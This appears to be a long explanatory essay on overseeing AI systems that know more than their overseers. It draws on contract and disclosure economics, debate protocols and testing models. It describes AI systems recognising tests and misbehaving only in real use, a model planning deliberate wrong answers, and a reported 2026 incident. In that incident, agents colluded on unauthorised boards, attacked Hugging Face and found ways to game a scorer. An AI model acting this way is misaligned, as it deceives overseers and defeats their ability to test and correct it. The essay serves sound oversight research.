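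Some of the economic results they review concern what an overseer should know. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, an agent has less reason to investigate if the principal knows enough to overrule it. The principal may therefore gain by staying uninformed, because this makes her promise not to interfere credible. If this carries over to AI, giving an overseer more information could lead the system to investigate less.

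They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might indicate how well aligned it is. Being overruled is worse for a system whose aims are further from the human's, so a badly aligned system should be more reluctant to ask. But they point out that counting questions wouldn't be enough, because such a system could ask often about matters where it already agrees with the human and not about the rest.

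### Payment, liability and participation

Applying contract theory to a trained system requires something that corresponds to the contract, and Rauba and colleagues suggest deployment. A system that hides its aims in order to be released is then a case of hidden information, and one that secretly works against its user afterwards is a case of hidden action. They think this makes newer terms for AI scheming unnecessary. But the comparison is useful only if the economists' remedies also work for AI systems, and those remedies mostly rely on pay.

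Training rewards work very differently from wages. An employer usually has to offer enough to keep a worker from going elsewhere, but a model can't decline to be trained. The miner earns a rent because the owner can't fine him, whereas developers can give a model any negative reward. Rewards also cost developers no money, so a developer training an AI miner could reward it for gold, get hard work and keep all 1,500. The standard sources of agency rent therefore disappear, and the remaining problem is that rewards can depend only on what the developers observe.

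After training, an AI system may receive no reward at all. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace a wage, if the system has a use for it. Threats of retraining or shutdown likewise work as penalties only if the system's objective gives it a reason to avoid them. People and companies, rather than AI systems, pay fines and damages. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on both the law and the economics of agency. For questions of liability, it may be more natural to treat the developer as the agent, because a company can pay damages, respond to prices and decide not to offer a product.

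A principal may also have to learn what an agent wants while dealing with it. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a principal who can't see the agent's payoffs or actions. She sees only her own results and the agent's reports, which may be false. With the paper's method, her average loss per round, compared with the best mechanism, approaches zero, shrinking roughly tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. The method delays her response to the agent's reports, so the agent benefits from a lie only later. This works because the agent values later rewards less, and nobody knows whether a trained system would be impatient in this way.

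The cheap-talk model is the part of the economics that carries over to AI most easily, because it works without pay or penalties and the budget adviser only has to prefer some of the overseer's decisions to others. But the model assumes that the overseer knows the adviser's bias. If training produced that bias by accident, she may not even know its direction.

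## Knowing more by computing more

The budget adviser knows more than the overseer because it has observed something she hasn't. A system can also know more because it has computed more from the same observations, and the Bayesian models can't represent this.

### What an ideal Bayesian already knows

Suppose a system and its overseer are both given the number 8,633 and asked for its prime factors. The overseer could try dividing by the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. She would succeed at the 24th prime, 89, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. If the system gave her the factors, she could check them with one multiplication.

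An ideal Bayesian who has seen a number gains nothing from being told its factors, and has nothing to check. She gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what she has seen, and the factors follow from the number. A signal that shows both the number and its factors is no more informative, in the garbling sense, than one that shows only the number, because a fixed rule turns the number into its factors.

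A modeller could make the overseer unsure by adding a state in which 83 divides 8,633, but that state contradicts arithmetic. The model would also still leave out the work of dividing, which is the only difference between the two parties.

The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of multiplying them together grows with the size of the number. Adding two digits to a large number makes trial division take almost ten times as much work, but makes the multiplication only slightly longer. Better factoring methods exist, but nobody knows one that is efficient for very large numbers on an ordinary computer.

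### A weak judge and a strong prover

Complexity theorists describe this gap by counting steps. They call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In these models, the overseer is a judge limited to efficient algorithms, and the AI system is a prover that can compute much more. Mattsson and colleagues used the same tools to compare players with different computing power.

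P is the class of problems that the judge can solve alone. NP is the class of problems for which, whenever the answer is "yes", a prover can give her evidence that she can check efficiently, such as a factor.

Some true answers seem to have no such evidence. To confirm that a move in Go is the best one, the judge would have to consider every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed getting the replies from a second AI. In their game, two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human picks the winner. Each AI's training rewards it for winning. If H is the judge's procedure and q the question, an AI that speaks first can be sure of winning a two-step debate when

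there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = "yes".

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", and so allows harder questions.

One small example involves counting primes. Suppose one AI, the proposer, claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test all 16. The proposer has to say how many of the 7 are in each half of the range, and the other AI, the critic, picks the half where it thinks the count is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until one number is left, which the judge can test.

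| Range under dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

At each step the judge only checks that the counts for the two halves add up to the previous count. At the end she tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares the critic the winner. If a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so a critic that can count primes can always find a false count to challenge next. If the proposer had said 6 and divided it correctly, every path would have ended at a true claim. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate takes 20 splits and the judge still tests only one number.

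Irving and colleagues prove that, with a suitable efficient judge, optimal play in a debate of polynomial length leads to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits of the debate the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

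The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best possible statement, however much computation this takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore present the theorem as an analogy. They say debate will work only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a question that experiments have to settle.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The critic in the prime-counting debate has to know which half contains the false count. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

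They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can run a fast test that proves a number isn't prime without finding its factors. It therefore knows that one of the two claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to keep identifying the false claim as the ranges are split further. If it guesses, the debate almost always ends at a range that contains no factor, and the judge sees a true claim.

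The judge can't just side with whoever says there is an error, because a dishonest debater can say this about a sound argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If she checks 100 steps at random, she has a 10% chance of finding the false one. The other 90% of the time, she sees only true steps, as she would if the argument were sound.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a careful judge, since a proof about a primality test looks very different from a claim about unsearched ranges. But they found no such difference in the physics questions their debaters argued about. The honest arguments there were also long, with about 30 claims before they were half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side on it, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

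Most of the theorem's promise disappears if the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can then trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources. Debate's complexity class falls from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also flip coins.

### Making every step checkable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the proposer write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step that it considers false, and the judge checks only that step. Because each step is easy, an honest critic can check them all and find any flaw. The honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

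Another version allows for steps that people disagree about. In one example, an AI proposer reviews research on caffeine and learning, and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the raters' probabilities. If each of these shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than K points.

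The main condition is that a complete, human-checkable argument exists and is short enough to write. For example, a coding agent would have to explain how and why every part of its program works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that humans can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when there is a short version that an AI could check. The debaters also have to predict human judgments very accurately, and the proofs don't cover a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions.

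### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that explores only part of a long argument and doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, earning a reward if it is right. The AIs repeat these steps on the chosen part until they reach a last part, which a human judges.

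Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither AI can identify it. The estimator can report that exactly one part is false, which implies that the conclusion is false, and give each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little by disputing it.

The protocol has two guarantees:

- An honest estimator does well on average against any dishonest prover. It needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided that each claim has few parts.
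- An honest prover wins if it can answer every part correctly and its argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing. If a conclusion depends on all 100 of its parts being true, ρ is 100. If it depends on a majority of studies supporting a drug, and two thirds do, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority.

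The protocol therefore rejects some arguments that are correct but delicate. This is safer than accepting incorrect arguments, but it makes the system less useful. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is small, at 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels it is 1/4,096, which may be hard to detect in training. An earlier preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

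*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument, in which the critic can choose parts to check at random. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance (about one in four) of picking one that doesn't support the claim, without knowing beforehand which those are. If the proposer said that only 50 papers supported the claim, a single error could overturn it, and the critic might have to check all 50. In that case, the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses.

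If the verdict on each paper depends on a similar vote, and so on for three levels, one run of the debate exposes a false claim at least 1/4³ = 1/64 of the time. Two hundred runs expose it about 96% of the time. They take 200 human judgments, while checking everything would take about 970,000.

The guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. In the newer protocol, honesty is the best strategy on each question whatever the other side does, as long as a stable argument exists. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only query human judgment can work with far fewer than ρ^d judgments. When every step of an argument has to be true, ρ^d is the total number of steps, so debate doesn't save the judge any work.

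### Managing with one AI

Debate requires two AIs of similar ability that really oppose each other. Theorists proved decades ago that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, if the judge asks it random questions. But their proof uses a full mathematical description of the problem, and nobody has such a description of human judgment.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one prover can still be enough if the conclusion holds even when a small share of judgments are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample. This condition is close to stability, so the single-prover protocol also excludes delicate arguments. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) takes a similar approach but lets the judge return the prover to an earlier point and question it again. The paper tests this on a small image task,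 though according to the paper, the judge could have estimated the answer there with about as little effort without a prover.

### When the judge makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who sometimes carries out a check wrongly, but its guarantees require someone to supply a limit on how often this happens.

A few wrong verdicts from the judge during training may lead debaters to make many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from her verdicts. In some of its cases, the best learner gives d wrong answers in total if the judge is always right, but at least a constant times d × k if k of her verdicts are wrong. A learner that is shown the correct answer after each attempt makes little more than k extra mistakes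 in the long run if k of those corrections are false. Debaters see only verdicts, so one bad verdict can mislead them for longer.

### Experiments with debate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. A judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single "consultant" model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and others had no help.

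| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, the model judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with a consultant. This supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who have all the facts but can't work out what follows from them.

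*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that case by showing weaker models a programming or logic problem with a stronger model's answer and asking whether the answer was right. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique was about as useful as a full debate. Five pairs are too few to establish that these two conditions explain the results, but developers could check for both before relying on debate.

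People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about technologies such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two AIs raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (guessing would give 50%), while a single AI adviser made no significant difference. Debate corrected some misconceptions, but people still got about two in five questions wrong. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but most others showed no comparable gain.

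Using debate for training is harder, because the critic may learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

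This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

### How far behind the judge can be

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Models were rated on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They played games as either the overseer or the system trying to defeat oversight. In debates on one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. When the task was to hide a malicious function in a program, extra ability helped the models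 hiding it more than the models looking for it.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" calculates the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps, the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. All of these fall as the system gets stronger. The debate figure is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the two debaters won't cooperate to deceive the judge.

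Even the best of these odds would be far too low for a dangerous system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production as of October 2026.

### What debate cannot certify

Debate can establish a claim only if the judge can follow an entire argument for it. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write an argument that would convince a layperson step by step. A doctor who has seen thousands of scans may be right to worry about one without being able to say why. A model trained on millions of scans could be in the same position, and a critic with the same training might reach the same conclusion and also be unable to explain it to the judge.

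Lechner and colleagues think most of AI's advantage will be of this kind. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems efficiently. When an AI seems to do so, as AlphaFold did in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. If so, factoring is a misleading example of what AI systems know. But a learned hunch can still lead to an answer that is easy to check, such as a proof or a bug, so checking can still be useful.

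Debate also can't settle a fact that only the AI has observed. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The debaters in the story experiment could prove a point with a genuine quotation, but a coding agent that has deleted its only log has no such evidence to quote. A second AI could accuse it of lying, and the judge would have no way to tell which was right. Researchers on eliciting latent knowledge hope to uncover hidden facts such as what aim a system acquired in training, but debate can't settle that either unless someone finds evidence the judge can inspect.

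## A system that may have learned something without anyone noticing

An AI can often show evidence for a fact that only it has observed. A coding agent that has tested its own program can attach the test report, and software can confirm the report is genuine. Whether the agent will attach it depends a good deal on whether the overseer knows the report exists.

Acquisition of information is overt if the overseer can see that the system has learned something, even if she can't see what, and covert if she can't see that it has learned anything. For example, acquisition is overt when a reviewer knows that an agent ran a second test but not how the test came out.

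### When she knows that it knows

Suppose the agent tries its program on a large set of inputs and finds the share that the program handles correctly. Before the trial, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The overseer rates the program at the share she expects it to handle, and the agent wants the highest possible rating. The agent can show her the true result or say nothing. It can't fake a result, unlike the budget adviser, whose messages nobody could check.

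If the overseer ignored the agent's silence, she would rate a silent agent's program at 1/2. An agent with a result above 1/2 would then reveal it. Silence would therefore imply a result of at most 1/2, or 1/4 on average, so an agent with a result above 1/4 would do better to reveal it. Repeating this reasoning lowers the cut-off to 1/8, then 1/16, and so on. No cut-off above zero is stable, because the results below a cut-off always average less than the cut-off. In equilibrium, the agent reveals everything, and the overseer assumes that a silent agent has the worst possible result.

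Economists call this unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the buyer knows that the seller has counted them and the seller says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. If the seller says "at least six", she concludes that there are exactly six. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them.

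This helps oversight, because the overseer gets the facts without inspecting anything herself. But it works only if showing the evidence takes nothing off the agent's rating. If disclosure takes off an amount c, the agent stays silent about results below a cut-off. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* defines this cut-off as the result that, minus c, equals the average of the results below it. Since the agent's results are uniform, the cut-off is 2c. If preparing a report takes 0.05 off the agent's rating, it keeps quiet about any result below 0.1, even though the overseer knows it has one.

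The buyer also needs time to read the data. In another version of Milgrom's model, she can take in only some of it, and in one equilibrium the salesman shows her the most favourable items. She can still infer that everything else is no better than the worst item she sees. If an agent with 400 results shows ten, and the lowest of them is 0.9, the other 390 are at most 0.9.

That inference depends on her knowing how many results there were. Suppose the agent runs ten trials whose scores are pure chance, each uniform between 0 and 1, and shows her only the best. That score will average 10/11, or about 0.91. An overseer who thinks the agent ran a single trial will take this as a typical score. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. He suggested dropping this assumption by making the amount of data random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue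 the idea.

### When it may have learned nothing

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt their firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has learned nothing or is hiding bad news, so managers disclose only part of their information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

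In the coding example, suppose the agent ran the trial with probability p, and can't prove that it didn't. It shows results above some cut-off t and withholds the rest. The cut-off follows in four steps:

1. The overseer hears nothing in two cases. With probability 1 − p there was no trial, and the program is worth 1/2 on average. With probability p × t there was a trial with a result below t, and such results average t/2.
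2. Her rating of a silent agent's program is therefore [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].
3. An agent with a result of exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and staying silent, so this rating equals t. Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0.
4. Writing s for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is t = s/(1 + s).

By the same algebra, the agent is silent with probability s, and a fraction 1 − s of silent agents are hiding a result.

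| Chance that the agent ran the trial | It withholds results below | How often it is silent | Share of silent agents hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 1/6 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 1/11 | 10% | 90% |

Even when she is 96% sure that the agent ran the trial, it can hide the worst sixth of its results. To bring the cut-off down to 0.01, she would have to be about 99.99% sure.

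An overseer who knows the agent's policy has calibrated beliefs, like the user who knows when an assistant blanks her screen. When p is 0.75, she rates the programs of silent agents at 1/3, which is their average value. But she gives that same rating to a program that handles no inputs and to one that nobody has tried, which is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that ran no trial is therefore rated too low because other agents conceal bad results. Smith points out that the average rating is the same under any disclosure rule, so the agent gains nothing overall from being able to hide results. It hides them because doing so raises its rating whenever it has a bad one.

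The calculation goes wrong if her estimate of p is wrong. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent ran the trial, the true chance is 75%, and the agent knows what she thinks. She then values a silent agent's program at 0.49, and the agent withholds any result below that. Silent agents' programs are actually worth 0.35 on average, so she is now wrong on average as well as in particular cases, and reasoning more carefully from the same estimate won't correct the error.

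*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion about a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result, and some information always stays hidden in equilibrium.

Overseers may be able to force an agent to disclose some of what it has withheld. Jung and Kwon observe that bad news from another source can prompt a manager to disclose something slightly better, which reveals that he had been withholding it. Suppose p is 0.75 and an outside reviewer proves that the program handles at most half of its inputs. Every quantity in the calculation halves, so the cut-off falls from 1/3 to 1/6. An agent with a result of 0.3 now discloses it, showing that it had the result all along. This works on an agent that cares only about its current rating, but one that expects punishment for having withheld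 the result would have a reason to keep withholding it. In a model of managers who can disclose at different times, *Not Only What But also When* finds that the market interprets later disclosures more favourably.

A better remedy is to make the acquisition overt. A log that shows only that a trial took place, without the result, is enough to restore unravelling. A log also works if it is complete enough for an agent that ran no trial to prove that it ran none. Neither kind of log is available for what a system learned in training, because developers have no list of what a network has learned that they could check.

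Real managers disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that the models could not explain how often managers forecast bad results. Smith suggests that managers also care about lawsuits and about a reputation for being forthcoming. An AI system trained to report failures might likewise disclose more bad news than the table predicts, since the table describes a system whose training has taught it only to get high ratings.

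### Worlds that look the same

The disclosure models assume that the overseer can at least assign a probability to the system having learned something. A simple bound shows how badly she can do without that probability.

Suppose a system is either safe or dangerous, and everything the overseer can observe is equally likely in both cases. Approving the system gains 10 if it is safe and loses 40 if it is dangerous. Refusing it is worth 0. Since the two worlds look the same to her, any rule she follows must approve with the same probability q in both. Her regret, measured against the best choice for the world she is in, is

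10 × (1 − q) if the system is safe, and 40 × q if it is dangerous.

Increasing q lowers one regret and raises the other. Both are 8 at q = 0.2, so no rule can guarantee a regret below 8. If she always refuses, her regret could be 10, and if she always approves, it could be 40. In general, with a possible gain of g and a possible loss of l, the lowest regret she can guarantee is gl/(g + l).

The bound applies however clever the overseer is, because the facts she has are compatible with both worlds. In the debates about long arguments, a judge with more time could have worked out the answer herself, but more thought doesn't help here. The overseer needs an observation that would differ between the two worlds.

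With a prior, she can choose well on average. If she puts the chance of danger at 10%, approving is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so she should approve, as she should whenever the chance of danger is below 20%. But she still loses 40 if she approves in the dangerous world.

### Tests that the system may recognise

Testing is the usual way to tell the two worlds apart. It works less well on a system that can recognise tests, because the overseer may not know whether the system has recognised one, which would be a further information asymmetry between them.

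Keep the 10% prior, and suppose that a safe system passes every test. A dangerous one recognises a test 90% of the time and then behaves well. When it doesn't recognise the test, it misbehaves and she catches it. It therefore passes a single test with probability 0.9, and after one pass her estimate of danger is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 9.1%.

The value of running more tests depends on how a system's recognition of one test relates to its recognition of the others. If recognition is independent across tests, a dangerous system passes ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the system recognises either every test or none, perhaps because they all share a giveaway that it may have learned, it passes all of them with probability 90%, however many there are.

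| Clean tests | Chance of danger if recognition is independent | Chance of danger if it is all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 9.1% |

With the stakes from the previous example, approving after ten clean tests and refusing otherwise is worth about 7.6 if recognition is independent, and 5.4 if it is all or nothing. Approving without tests was worth 5, and perfect knowledge would be worth 9. The tests also lower the regret she can guarantee, but only from 8 to about 5.8 in the independent case and 7.8 in the all-or-nothing case.

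She probably won't know which case she is in, and she can't work it out from the results, because every test so far has come back clean. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, ten clean tests leave her estimate at 6.5%, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 4.8%. To get lower, she needs a different kind of test without the same giveaway.

A system can behave differently in tests without intending to deceive anyone. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with evolving digital organisms. The researchers didn't want the organisms to replicate quickly, and measured how fast they replicated in particular test episodes. The population evolved to replicate quickly at all other times.

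A system may also recognise a test and change its behaviour as a result. Kovařík and colleagues give an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the real test might be whether it would answer wrongly on purpose, and gave correct answers.

How often a system suspects a test during ordinary use also matters. Suppose it suspects one in 90% of tests. If it also did so in 90% of ordinary tasks, its suspicion would carry no information about whether it was being tested. If it did so in only 50% of ordinary tasks, an input that raised no suspicion would be 0.50/0.10 = 5 times as likely in real use as in a test. A dangerous system could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and wait to misbehave until an input raised no suspicion.

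### A system that plans around the tests

Kovařík and colleagues work out when an AI system benefits from waiting until after testing to misbehave. In their main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, uses it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would prefer to write insecure code once the company is using it.

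A naive argument for safety assumes that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at a fixed rate, say on 1% of tasks. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant chooses its rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, and gains 1 from each insecure program it gets into use and nothing from anything else. If it writes insecure code with probability x on every task, its expected gain is

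(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000x.

This is largest at x = 1/1,001. A misaligned assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, and it slips in about ten insecure programs if it does. An assistant that passes still has a 27% chance of being misaligned. Even so, the tests probably catch a misaligned assistant, and the risk of being caught keeps it well behaved on 99.9% of tasks.

Game theorists would say this assistant has imperfect recall, because a copy in use can't remember finishing its tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that testing an agent in simulation depends on the agent being unable to tell simulation from reality.

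Kovařík and colleagues then consider an assistant that can sometimes tell whether it is being tested, a case Eric Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each task either reveals whether it is a test or real use, or gives no clue. The assistant always complies when it knows it is being tested and always misbehaves when it knows it is in real use. When it has no clue, its behavior depends on whether clues are more common in tests or in real use. If tests usually contain clues, the absence of one suggests real use, so the assistant misbehaves and more tests may catch it. If real use usually contains clues, the absence of one suggests a test, so the assistant complies until it is certain it is in real use, and more tests achieve nothing.

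Real use doesn't have to give itself away often. With the payoffs above and tests that never do so, it is enough if one real task in 1,000 does:

| What the misaligned assistant can tell | Where it writes insecure code | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't plan | 1% of all tasks | 0.004% | 100 |
| Nothing | 0.1% of all tasks | 37% | 10 |
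| Recognises one real task in 1,000 | Only on those tasks | 100% | 10 |
| Always knows where it is | All real tasks | 100% | 10,000 |

An assistant that can recognise one in a thousand real tasks as real does as much damage as one that can recognise none, and the company never catches the first assistant in testing. Adding tests makes waiting for a recognisably real task more attractive, because misbehaving without a sign that the task is real becomes riskier.

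Planning also changes the earlier figures for the system that has an independent 90% chance of recognising each test. Those figures assumed that it misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. If it faced 100 tests and could never be sure that it was in use, it would do better to misbehave on only a tenth of the tasks where it saw no sign of a test. It would then pass all 100 tests about 37% of the time, and after a clean pass the overseer's probability that the system is dangerous would be 3.9% instead of close to zero. The extra tests would still make a dangerous system misbehave on only a tenth of real tasks instead of nearly all of them.

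These results are sensitive to the system's preferences. An assistant that recognises nothing would do best never to write insecure code if it also gained, from each task it did properly, as little as a thousandth of what it gained from an insecure program. Nobody knows a trained system's preferences that precisely. Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking results about a model as results about the world. For example, a large enough test set can make a system safe in the case with indistinguishable tests, but it would not guarantee safety if the system sometimes knows it is in use. It also would not guarantee safety if the system has a harmful action that the evaluators can't distinguish from good behaviour, because the system could take that action in every test and still pass.

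Testing before release is only one part of oversight. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, also covers monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents.

### What the agents and their overseers knew in July 2026

One such investigation shows how an assumption behind these calculations can fail. The models that multiply probabilities across tests take for granted that what happens in one run can't affect another. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them shared information on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs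 who knew what:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| From May | According to OpenAI's later account, agents in training were already using unauthorised boards |
| July 8 | An agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others found it within hours |
| July 9 | A later agent with the same task as the board's founder received the founder's findings |
| July 11 | Most agents active on the board were taking part in the attack |
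| July 13 | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| July 29 | Outside investigators began work at OpenAI |
| August 26 | METR published its report |

The July 9 entry is the most damaging to the testing models. An agent with imperfect recall can't remember an earlier copy's test, but this one could read about it. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended. Anyone who treated the 1,200 runs as independent tests would have been far too confident in the results. The runs were closer to the all-or-nothing case, in which one agent's discovery is soon available to all.

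The agents were also wrong about what their overseers knew. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers that the automated scorer checked for, but they held back because they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have cheated successfully. The standard models assume that both sides know the rules of the game, but here each side was mistaken about something important. The agents' mistake happened to protect the benchmark, but a test designer couldn't have counted on it.

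Some of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. Many of these agents were very confident that their tasks were impossible, and their overseers would have wanted to know. In the disclosure models, a system reveals favorable evidence because doing so raises the overseer's rating. An agent that wanted a passing score had nothing to gain from proving that its task couldn't be done, so the incentive that produces unravelling was missing.

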